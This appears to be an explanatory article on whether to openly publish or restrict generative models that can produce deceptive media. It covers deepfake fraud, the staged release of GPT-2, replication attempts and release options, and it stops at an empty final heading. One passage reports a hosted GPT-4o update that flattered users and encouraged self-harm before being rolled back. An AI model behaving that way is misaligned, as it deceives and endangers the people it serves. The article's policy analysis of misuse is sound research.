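# Open publication and controlled release of generative models that can produce deceptive media

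## Why do researchers expect openness, and why do deceptive media challenge it?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new text, sound, images or video. Its developers can publish it for anyone to download, let others use it on the developers' own servers, or keep it private. Researchers in machine learning, the field that produces these programs, have a strong custom of publishing their work. But some generative models can imitate a particular person's voice or face well enough to fool a colleague or a voter, and since the late 2010s researchers have argued about whether to make an exception for them. The argument is about deceptive media, meaning generated or altered content that someone presents as real or as another person's. The best-known kind is the deepfake, an image, video or recording in which a real person appears to do or say something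 they did not.

### What a release can contain

Developers start with code that defines a very large mathematical function and a procedure for adjusting it. They then supply training data, such as thousands of hours of recorded speech with transcripts. The procedure repeatedly compares the function's output with these examples and slightly changes the numbers inside the function until the output resembles the examples. Those numbers, called the model's weights, hold what the model learned, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

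A release can include a paper describing the method, the code, the training data, the weights, and a working tool such as a website that turns typed sentences into speech. These differ greatly in how much they help a stranger. A paper gives a skilled and well-funded team a chance to rebuild the model. Code saves that team labour but not the cost of training. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) contrast this with ordinary open-source software, because only a few organisations have the resources to develop a highly capable model, so sharing the code does not by itself spread the capability. Weights remove that obstacle because somebody else has already paid for the training. Anyone who has them can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as photographs of one woman. Someone with almost no skill can use a working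 tool.

Under hosted access, people use the model through the developer's servers and the weights stay private, so the developer can still refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, and the developer permanently loses that control. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, compare growing access to a ratchet because it generally can't be undone.

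Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that many people equate open models with open weights, although weights alone do not let outsiders reproduce a model or find out what went into it. Meta published the weights and architecture of its language model Llama 2, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not recognise it as open source. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the data. These gaps matter a lot to scientists but hardly matter to fraudsters, who can run a model without knowing what it was trained on.

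### Why the field publishes

Ovadya and Whittlestone write that researchers expect openness because they want their work to benefit all of society and want to criticise and extend one another's results. When a team reports that its model outperforms every rival, readers who have the code and weights can rerun the test, look for mistakes and build on the work, instead of having to take the team's word for it. Paris and colleagues credit freely shared programming frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow with speeding up the whole field.

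Another reason to expect openness is that it can spread control of the technology. Training a large model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the work. Smith and colleagues argue that closed models strengthen that dominance, because everyone else can use the technology only on the owners' terms. But openness doesn't spread control automatically, since, as the same researchers add, a dominant firm can also strengthen its position by publishing selectively and gathering free improvements from outside contributors.

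Machine-learning researchers showed how strongly they feel about open access in 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature announced a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In 2001 the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* had resigned en masse and founded a replacement that was free to readers and authors. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a statement on a university website whose signatories refused to submit papers to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, review for it or edit it. The statement was posted on a Saturday evening and had 2,160 signatures by Tuesday morning, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). Gizmodo Australia later put the count at well over 3,000, including people from Google and leading universities.

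The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors a fee. That fits the purpose Dietterich gave in infoDOCKET's *Why are AI researchers boycotting a new Nature journal* (2018), which was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with few resources. The boycott is limited evidence of support for releasing models, because the thousands of researchers who signed committed themselves to free papers and made no promise about code or weights. A person could sign and still think that some models should stay private.

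Researchers have never fully followed the custom of openness. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that many leave out the data, models or source code needed for straightforward replication. Researchers also choose which results to promote to the press. Their reasons for these choices are often practical or commercial. Whittlestone and Ovadya do not use this to justify more secrecy. But since researchers already withhold work for convenience and profit, the dispute is over whether the prospect of harm should also be an accepted reason.

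### What people do with the fakes

In most fields, researchers can tell an invention's intended use from its abuse, but this is hard with generated media. A team working on speech synthesis succeeds when listeners cannot tell the synthetic voice from a human one, and an impostor wants the same result. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "conflation problem" for cases like this, where the capability researchers are trying to build is also the one that can cause harm. Their example is convincing dialogue, which can be used to support people or to manipulate them at scale.

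Impersonation fraud is the most direct harm. In November 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men over an alleged $129 million fraud, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the accused targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An employee in accounting would get an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes image. The caller then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated, for instructions on wiring the money. These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three were pending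 when prosecutors announced the charges. The scheme was otherwise conventional. Prosecutors say one of the men worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The group used the generated voice in a type of confidence trick that already existed, a circumstance that Ovadya and Whittlestone had listed in 2019 among those that make misuse more likely.

Fabricated news reaches a larger and less attentive audience. In September 2026 a video on X showed US Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance" and saying "things are bad". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified it as AI-made. But at a summit Vance really had asked for "another chance", so a viewer who half remembered the remark had some reason to believe the clip.

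It is hard to say how common deceptive media are. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose what to check, so this share does not represent the internet as a whole, and Full Fact itself asks how many of these items do any harm. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Hany Farid, a specialist in digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Neither figure measures how many people changed their minds because of such content.

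Non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person that others make or share without consent, harms the person shown even if every viewer knows the image is fake. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone counted the harassment of journalists with face-swapping tools among the harms already happening, citing a *Washington Post* report on fake pornographic videos used to harass and humiliate women. Paris and colleagues treat such imagery as a central difficulty for anyone who supports unlimited openness.

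The last harm is that once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Writers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that the mere existence of the technology provides it. They gave two early cases, in which claims that a video was fake helped justify a coup attempt in Gabon and clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. By November 2026, *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") (Βλαχάκης, 2026) could cite genuine videos dismissed as AI, including cases involving the carmaker Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

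Doubt can spread even when nobody is provably lying. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. He did not identify the imagery, and Popular AI (2026) complained about this in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*. Some of it may well have been fabricated, but people who had filmed real violence could not show that he didn't mean their footage.

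Withholding a model might stop fraud by people who need access to it, but keeping one more model private does almost nothing to reduce the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss real recordings as fake. They need only an audience that has heard of deepfakes. A widely publicized announcement that a model is too dangerous to publish could even make the problem worse.

### Two principles that collide

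The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) supports open research but also supports restricting access in some cases. The Université de Montréal published the declaration, which sets out ten ethical principles, after a consultation in which more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people took part. Its principle of democratic participation states that "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all." Its principle of prudence says that developers should restrict open access to a system's algorithm when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is also highly probable.

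The drafters expected such conflicts. They said that no principle ranks above another, that circumstances may give one more weight, and that as a general rule each principle ends where another begins to apply. A developer can infer from this that a boundary exists, but not where it is. One possible boundary is between research, which would stay open, and finished systems, which might not, but this line is blurry in machine learning because a paper with its code and weights is practically the system.

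Deceptive media also fit the prudence clause badly. Misuse of a face-swapping model easily meets the clause's condition about probability, but it is much less clear that it meets the other condition, endangering "public health or safety", when the victim is one humiliated woman or one defrauded company. Elsewhere the drafters forbade using AI to imitate a person's appearance or voice in order to damage a reputation or manipulate people, but that rule applies to whoever makes the fake and doesn't help a researcher decide whether to publish the model.

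### What the two sides actually disagree about

Whittlestone and Ovadya started from these two principles, writing a few months after OpenAI divided the field by holding back its language model GPT-2. They grant that some people value openness for its own sake and will reject any restriction on principle. But they suspect most disagreements come from differing beliefs about how the world works, which evidence can change.

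One such belief concerns risk. People who worry about misuse fear fraud and propaganda, possibly on a catastrophic scale. Their opponents mainly fear that restrictions would leave a few rich laboratories and countries in control of the technology. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that secrecy might frighten the public by making a modest advance look dangerous. A fair comparison has to use marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from capable models being widely available in any form, including proprietary ones. In the $129 million case, for example, the published account of the indictment does not identify the software. If the callers rented a commercial voice service, keeping weights private would not have protected the victims.

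People also disagree about whether restriction works. If enough groups want a technology, one of them will build and release it whatever the others decide. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that two harmless-looking pieces of research can combine into a dangerous one, and that reviewing either piece alone would not catch this. The main argument for restriction is that it gives others time to prepare. Computer-security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish after the repair. Delaying the release of a voice model could likewise give telephone companies time to make callers' numbers harder to fake. But delay helps only if someone uses it, which is less certain for deceptive media than for software. A software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, while nobody in particular is responsible for keeping an accountant from trusting a familiar voice.

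In 2019, a person could accept that existing models did little harm and still want review procedures in place before stronger ones arrived. A sceptic could answer that much stronger models were a distant prospect, that they would not be dangerous, or that restrictions would fail regardless. The first answer has since proved wrong: in 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed to synthetic voices in financial crimes, and seven years later prosecutors describe criminals imitating a chief executive's face on a video call. But better models are not evidence against the claim that restrictions would fail.

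## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

On 14 February 2019 the San Francisco company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full version. A language model is a generative model for text that learns to predict the next word of a passage. By adding one predicted word after another, it can continue whatever opening a person types. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

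Laboratories had often kept models private for commercial reasons or convenience. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, wrote in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that none had ever done so in the name of safety.

OpenAI showcased GPT-2 with a story about unicorns. Someone typed two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report. Zhang noticed that the animals had one horn in the first generated sentence and four in the second. OpenAI admitted to other faults, such as descriptions of fires burning under water, and said that even on familiar subjects like Brexit, only about half of the attempts were reasonable. Zhang still rated the writing above any earlier language model's.

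### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text with a trained model, and a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. (Its early posts listed the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and its later posts as 124, 355 and 774 million.) It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. To reproduce the full model, an outsider would have had to collect millions of web pages, write the training program and pay for the computing.

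OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam, and phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. People could already write all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would make it much cheaper.

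OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results and publish them, and that withholding the model would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. So the copies that appeared later in the year don't by themselves prove OpenAI wrong. How much time the decision gave the field and how people used that time matter more.

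### The dispute in February

A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic specialists in language processing mostly disliked the decision. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to hold it back except to attract publicity.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, was more generous about OpenAI's motives and thought its staff might be sincerely worried. He had considered fake text a real risk since 2015, when he trained networks that could fabricate product reviews in a particular reviewer's style. But he couldn't see what withholding GPT-2 would achieve. He wrote that the model was good work in the mainstream of the field, and that any of dozens of equally strong laboratories might have made the same advance within a month or two.

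OpenAI's handling of the press made matters worse. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the company had emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they not publish before an agreed time, which is why so many alarming stories appeared on the same day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that a few journalists had tried the full model while academic researchers could not. One resulting headline included the words "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF wrote that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks about the danger, and that outsiders had no way to study those risks or look for remedies.

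That complaint has held up better than the charge of publicity-seeking because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In February 2019 nobody outside OpenAI could tell how dangerous GPT-2 was. EFF also worried about the precedent. A few rich laboratories already did much of the leading research and had commercial reasons to keep their data and code secret. The custom of openness put some social pressure on them to publish anyway, and EFF thought a respected laboratory had just weakened that custom. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with the private reporting of software flaws, partly because OpenAI had set no date for publication.

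Zhang argued instead from the difference between destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about a virus doesn't protect anybody from it, he argued, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people have heard of it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society was more or less unharmed because everyone knew about Photoshop. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should make GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible.

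Zhang's argument for release has problems. OpenAI could show what the model could do by publishing samples, as it did, without releasing the weights. General suspicion also makes it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, added that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang also had to withdraw some of the evidence. The essay had described GPT-2's unselected output as too incoherent for direct misuse, but Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that the essay linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang then added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

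Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. OpenAI never announced a fixed date, but by the end of the year it had done roughly what Zhang asked.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave the company's broadest defence in August, in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create those examples where none existed. On this view, holding back GPT-2 was partly practice, and whether the model was truly dangerous mattered less. People who worked on AI policy largely accepted this argument. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown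 University recorded mostly positive reactions from them, even though they granted that this model might not be especially risky.

If a laboratory raises the alarm over a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, people may take the next alarm less seriously. Clark's answer didn't address this weakness in the rehearsal defence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, hinted at it when he applauded the intention behind the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

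### From one release to four

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and look at the effects of each before the next. It also released the 355-million-parameter model, which it judged riskier than the first version but much less risky than the full one, and said that many groups could already train something similar. To let researchers study the output without the weights, it published about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting, including the full model.

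At the same time, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions privately with outside partners, which partly met EFF's demand for academic access. By August it had chosen four partner institutions, a small number for a field of many thousands of researchers. They worked under a non-commercial legal agreement that OpenAI published for others to copy. Cornell University studied how readers responded to generated news, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied what extremists could do with the model. A team at the University of Oregon tested for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether GPT-2's text stayed detectable after fine-tuning.

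OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model, with code and weights, in November.

*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists several other developers that copied OpenAI's caution. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people might abuse it. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that models of that size were already public. Grover's developers withheld the largest version of their model, which was similar to GPT-2 but made for news articles, partly because of OpenAI's argument.

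OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. This is the best evidence that restraint can spread without a law requiring it. But OpenAI also said that these conversations involved proprietary systems, and a company that plans to sell a model has a commercial reason not to give it away.

### What the partners and OpenAI found

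Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI reported this in August and said that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". A person had generated many GPT-2 samples and selected some to show readers. Kreps and McCain chose this method to imitate a real disinformation campaign, in which someone would presumably discard articles with obvious errors, such as fires burning underwater. The result therefore measures what a person could do with GPT-2 and is little evidence of what the model could do unattended.

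A later Cornell study compared the model's sizes directly. Readers rated the text's credibility out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote in November that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish. The results call for some caution because about 200 people read each model's output, all of it generated from a single news prompt, and the difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The scores are decent evidence that the full model added little credibility to one kind of short news story, but they are not evidence about phishing emails or impersonation, which were also on OpenAI's list.

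The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. This matters most for publishing weights, since a developer can't see how people fine-tune a model they have downloaded. The finding leaves open whether extremists would gain much, because they already write plenty of propaganda and a shortage of text may not be what limits their recruitment. Software did poorly at identifying the synthetic propaganda, but the researchers thought it could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

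OpenAI built a detector by training another language model to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It caught about 95% of the text from the full model. In August, however, the company had said that a detector in real use would probably have to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. For example, if a website receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are generated, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will catch 95 of the generated posts but also flag 495 posts by real people. About five out of six flagged posts would then be real. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag only around ten. OpenAI said its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining detection with human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from.

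OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for misuse, and no cases of it. MIT Technology Review reported that by August the company had seen several useful applications, including tools for completing code and correcting grammar.

The lack of visible misuse is hard to weigh as evidence. Spammers have no reason to disclose what software they use, and OpenAI's own research showed that generated text is difficult to recognise. The company acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Its observations are evidence against the idea that a wave of obvious abuse would follow each release, but small-scale abuse could easily have gone unnoticed. Until November, OpenAI itself had also released only smaller versions to the public.

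### Two attempts to copy the model

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its specialised chips, for free through a programme for researchers. Leahy noted that Google did not ask for formal qualifications.

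OpenAI's staff talked with Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, persuaded him. Leahy still agreed with most of his own case for publishing GPT-2, but he came to think that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. He kept the model private to help establish that habit.

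Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be weaker than he had first thought. He tested it properly with OpenAI's help and published the results in his *Addendum*. The test measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower scores are better. On three standard collections of text, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a cheap starting point for a better model and partly because publishing it would undercut what he had just said about restraint.

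Leahy's results suggest that a student could not copy GPT-2, although people often cite him as proof that one could. He had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed the paper closely, but small differences in how he set up the training still ruined the copy. By keeping its training code private, OpenAI had made replication harder, at least for a few months.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, succeeded where Leahy had failed. They had no experience with language models either. They started from the code for Grover, which its developers had shared even though they held back their largest model, and found that most of the settings also worked for GPT-2. OpenAI had kept its dataset secret, so they built their own using the method in OpenAI's paper, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Google provided the computing,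 which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the collections they tried.

The Brown team published the weights of its GPT-2 copy in August, soon after OpenAI's third release. They argued that since two beginners could copy the model, many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay offered little protection. They also believed large language models were the best tools for spotting generated text, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. The team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but never got an answer, although Leahy had talked with them for an hour. OpenAI could influence the people it talked to, but it had no regular way of finding everyone who was building a copy, and it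 said in August that it was often unclear whom to contact.

The students' dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than their model. People were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). It gave other researchers a public substitute for the dataset OpenAI had kept private as a precaution.

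### Could the findings have changed the decision?

OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan to release the full model. It didn't say how credible the text would have to be, or how much misuse it would have to see, to change the plan. The closest it came to setting a standard was saying how accurate detectors should be, and its own detector was much less accurate than that. OpenAI still published the full model, partly, it said, because doing so would help with detection.

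Based on the findings alone, a more cautious company might reasonably have kept the full model private into 2020. Readers found its text convincing, extremists could adapt the model, and software couldn't reliably detect its output.

The case for releasing the full model was that it would add little risk, since keeping it private would have denied a propagandist very little. By November anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model, which readers found about as credible as the full one. The Brown copy was also public, and OpenAI noted that other groups had released even larger language models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule after those larger models came out so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to study.

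The comparison OpenAI relied on was flawed, though, because each version looked only slightly riskier than the one before, which OpenAI had itself published. Credibility rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million-parameter model and the full model, more than four times the 0.19 that OpenAI cited in November. A developer who makes each release only slightly riskier than the last can approve every one without ever asking whether the total increase in risk is acceptable. If the Middlebury team had discovered something alarming in October, OpenAI could have cancelled the final release, but it could not have recalled the copies of the 774-million-parameter model that people already had.

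So the partner studies arrived too late to do much to stop a release. They would have mattered more if OpenAI had finished them before its August release and written down beforehand what result would make it wait.

About six months passed between the announcement of GPT-2 and the first public copy of comparable quality, longer than the month or two that Lipton had expected a strong laboratory to need. During those months researchers built detectors and the partners did their first experiments. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any fraud or propaganda, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful for a model this easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Looking back on the year, CSET found that researchers had still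 not agreed on firm rules about publication.

### What the same model costs now

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-2's original training run had cost about $43,000, close to the Brown students' figure for their own. His calculation appears in programmer Simon Willison's collection of notes, *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"*. By then, Karpathy could spend $73 to train a model on one rented machine in about three hours that beat GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years. By May 2024, training the smallest version of GPT-2 already cost $20 and took 90 minutes.

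A new model can have a better average score than an older one and still be worse at some things. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) was still trying in July 2026 to work out why OpenAI's original weights followed instructions better than the GPT-2-style models Thomas had trained. The difference now matters little for misuse, because someone who wants to write deceptive text can download much larger models for free instead of training a GPT-2.

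Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, reconsidered the episode in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his argument that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee how others will abuse it and still have a poor record of predicting when the abuse will come, how widespread it will be and how much damage it will do. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present restrictions, and he warned that governments seldom give back powers once they have them. He still stood by one recommendation from February 2019, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. In 2019 OpenAI had mostly had to do that tracking itself, by watching for signs of misuse that spammers and propagandists had reason to hide.

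## What can be withheld, from whom and for how long?

OpenAI had several options for GPT-2 between publishing it and withholding it, including a staged release. In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone listed such options because they thought the argument over whether to release was polarising researchers. They sorted them by content (what a developer releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A careless decision about any one of these can undo the precautions taken in the others.

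### What to release

A developer can release a ready-to-run system, a system that others can modify, source code, training data, trained models, a paper, or ideas for harmful uses. The developer can also release a limited version of any of these, such as a weaker model, part of a dataset, or a paper that only outlines the method.

Researchers can withhold ideas for harmful uses as well as software, because a public warning that cloned voices would suit telephone fraud also reaches fraudsters. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this risk an attention hazard. They use "product hazard" for software that people can use for harm without modifying it, and "data hazard" for detailed material, such as code or weights, that takes some technical ability to exploit. Precautions against these hazards can conflict. Keeping quiet about telephone fraud gives criminals fewer ideas, but telephone companies may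 need public pressure before they make callers' numbers harder to fake.

Withholding one piece of a system works only if the piece is hard to replace. In 2019, researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that users could either get no text at all or find a substitute for the missing code online. Shevlane thinks such half-measures fail because anyone with enough information to use a model at all can use it for anything, so no amount of information permits only the good uses.

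### When to release it

Immediate release is the norm. In a timed release, the developer sets a date and gives others until then to prepare, as computer-security researchers commonly do. With periodic evaluation, the developer checks at set intervals, perhaps every two months, whether defences have improved enough for release. In an event-triggered release, the developer waits for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technology. A staged release, like GPT-2's, can follow a fixed timetable or depend on events.

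These plans differ most in what happens when nobody can decide whether to publish. Under a timed release, the model comes out on a set date unless someone stops it. Under periodic evaluation, it stays private until a review favours publication, so a hesitant developer can delay publication indefinitely. A developer who waits for a rival to publish first leaves the decision to the least cautious group in the field, although by then its own release may add little harm.

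Developers also sometimes withhold weights for longer than they planned. The Chinese company Z.ai launched its language model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company intended. Z.ai missed its announced date for releasing the weights and published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation.

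Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, present the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example. Selected security partners tested the model first, more users then got hosted access, and the weights were released last. But some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, so their assessment isn't independent. Two weeks is also very little time. Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later wrote that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

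A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

### Whom to release it to

Ovadya and Whittlestone list four kinds of distribution. A developer can give the public access, with more or less publicity. It can take applications and decide each one separately, perhaps attaching conditions. It can use safety levels, so that a person or organisation that passes one audit gets access to everything classified at that level. Finally, research groups that already trust one another can form a community and share files within it.

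Small teams struggle to judge each applicant. In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone described researchers using "error-prone ad-hoc Googling" to work out whether strangers were malicious. Safety levels would spare researchers this work, but somebody would have to pay for the audits. Informal communities cost little, though they presumably favour people who already know someone in a relevant laboratory.

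All these checks are weaker if the approved person receives a file, because they can copy it. Solaiman notes that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users are sharing passwords, screens or the weights. Solaiman still counts selection as a useful barrier, and it probably is one against people who would misuse a model only if they could get it easily.

### What the developer can still do afterwards

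Solaiman's gradient puts six forms of release on a line from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, the developer keeps full control of the model and outsiders can't use it at all. Google's image generator Imagen started there. Staged release comes next, but it fits the line awkwardly because a model released in stages moves along the line over time.

The two middle positions are forms of hosted access. People can use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney, or through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. OpenAI originally offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API.

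Developers of downloadable models, such as Meta's OPT-175B, publish the weights but may keep other components private. Developers of fully open models publish everything. One example is BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project. Its licence forbids certain uses, but such licences are hard to enforce when nobody can see what people do with their copies.

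The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a later scale with seven levels, which leaves out staged release and adds a level at which customers can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. This makes hosted models less distinct from open ones, since fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even when the weights stay private.

The biggest change along the release gradient comes when the weights become public. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer loses all of these powers over downloaded copies.

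*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. If someone had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

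Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model's files. This is a real obstacle for casual abusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person can look for a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

Hosted access has limits too. A company that runs a voice service can see the sentence a customer types, but usually not whether the customer then uses the recording in a scam or in a play. The company can withdraw the model, but not a recording the customer has already saved. This matters a lot for deceptive media because the harm often comes from a single file.

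Engineers have tried to create options between hosting a model and publishing it. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. Hardware locking ties a model to certified machines, which many smaller developers couldn't afford. The developer could also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the smallest GPT-2 had 124 million.

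### Lending the tool and keeping the file

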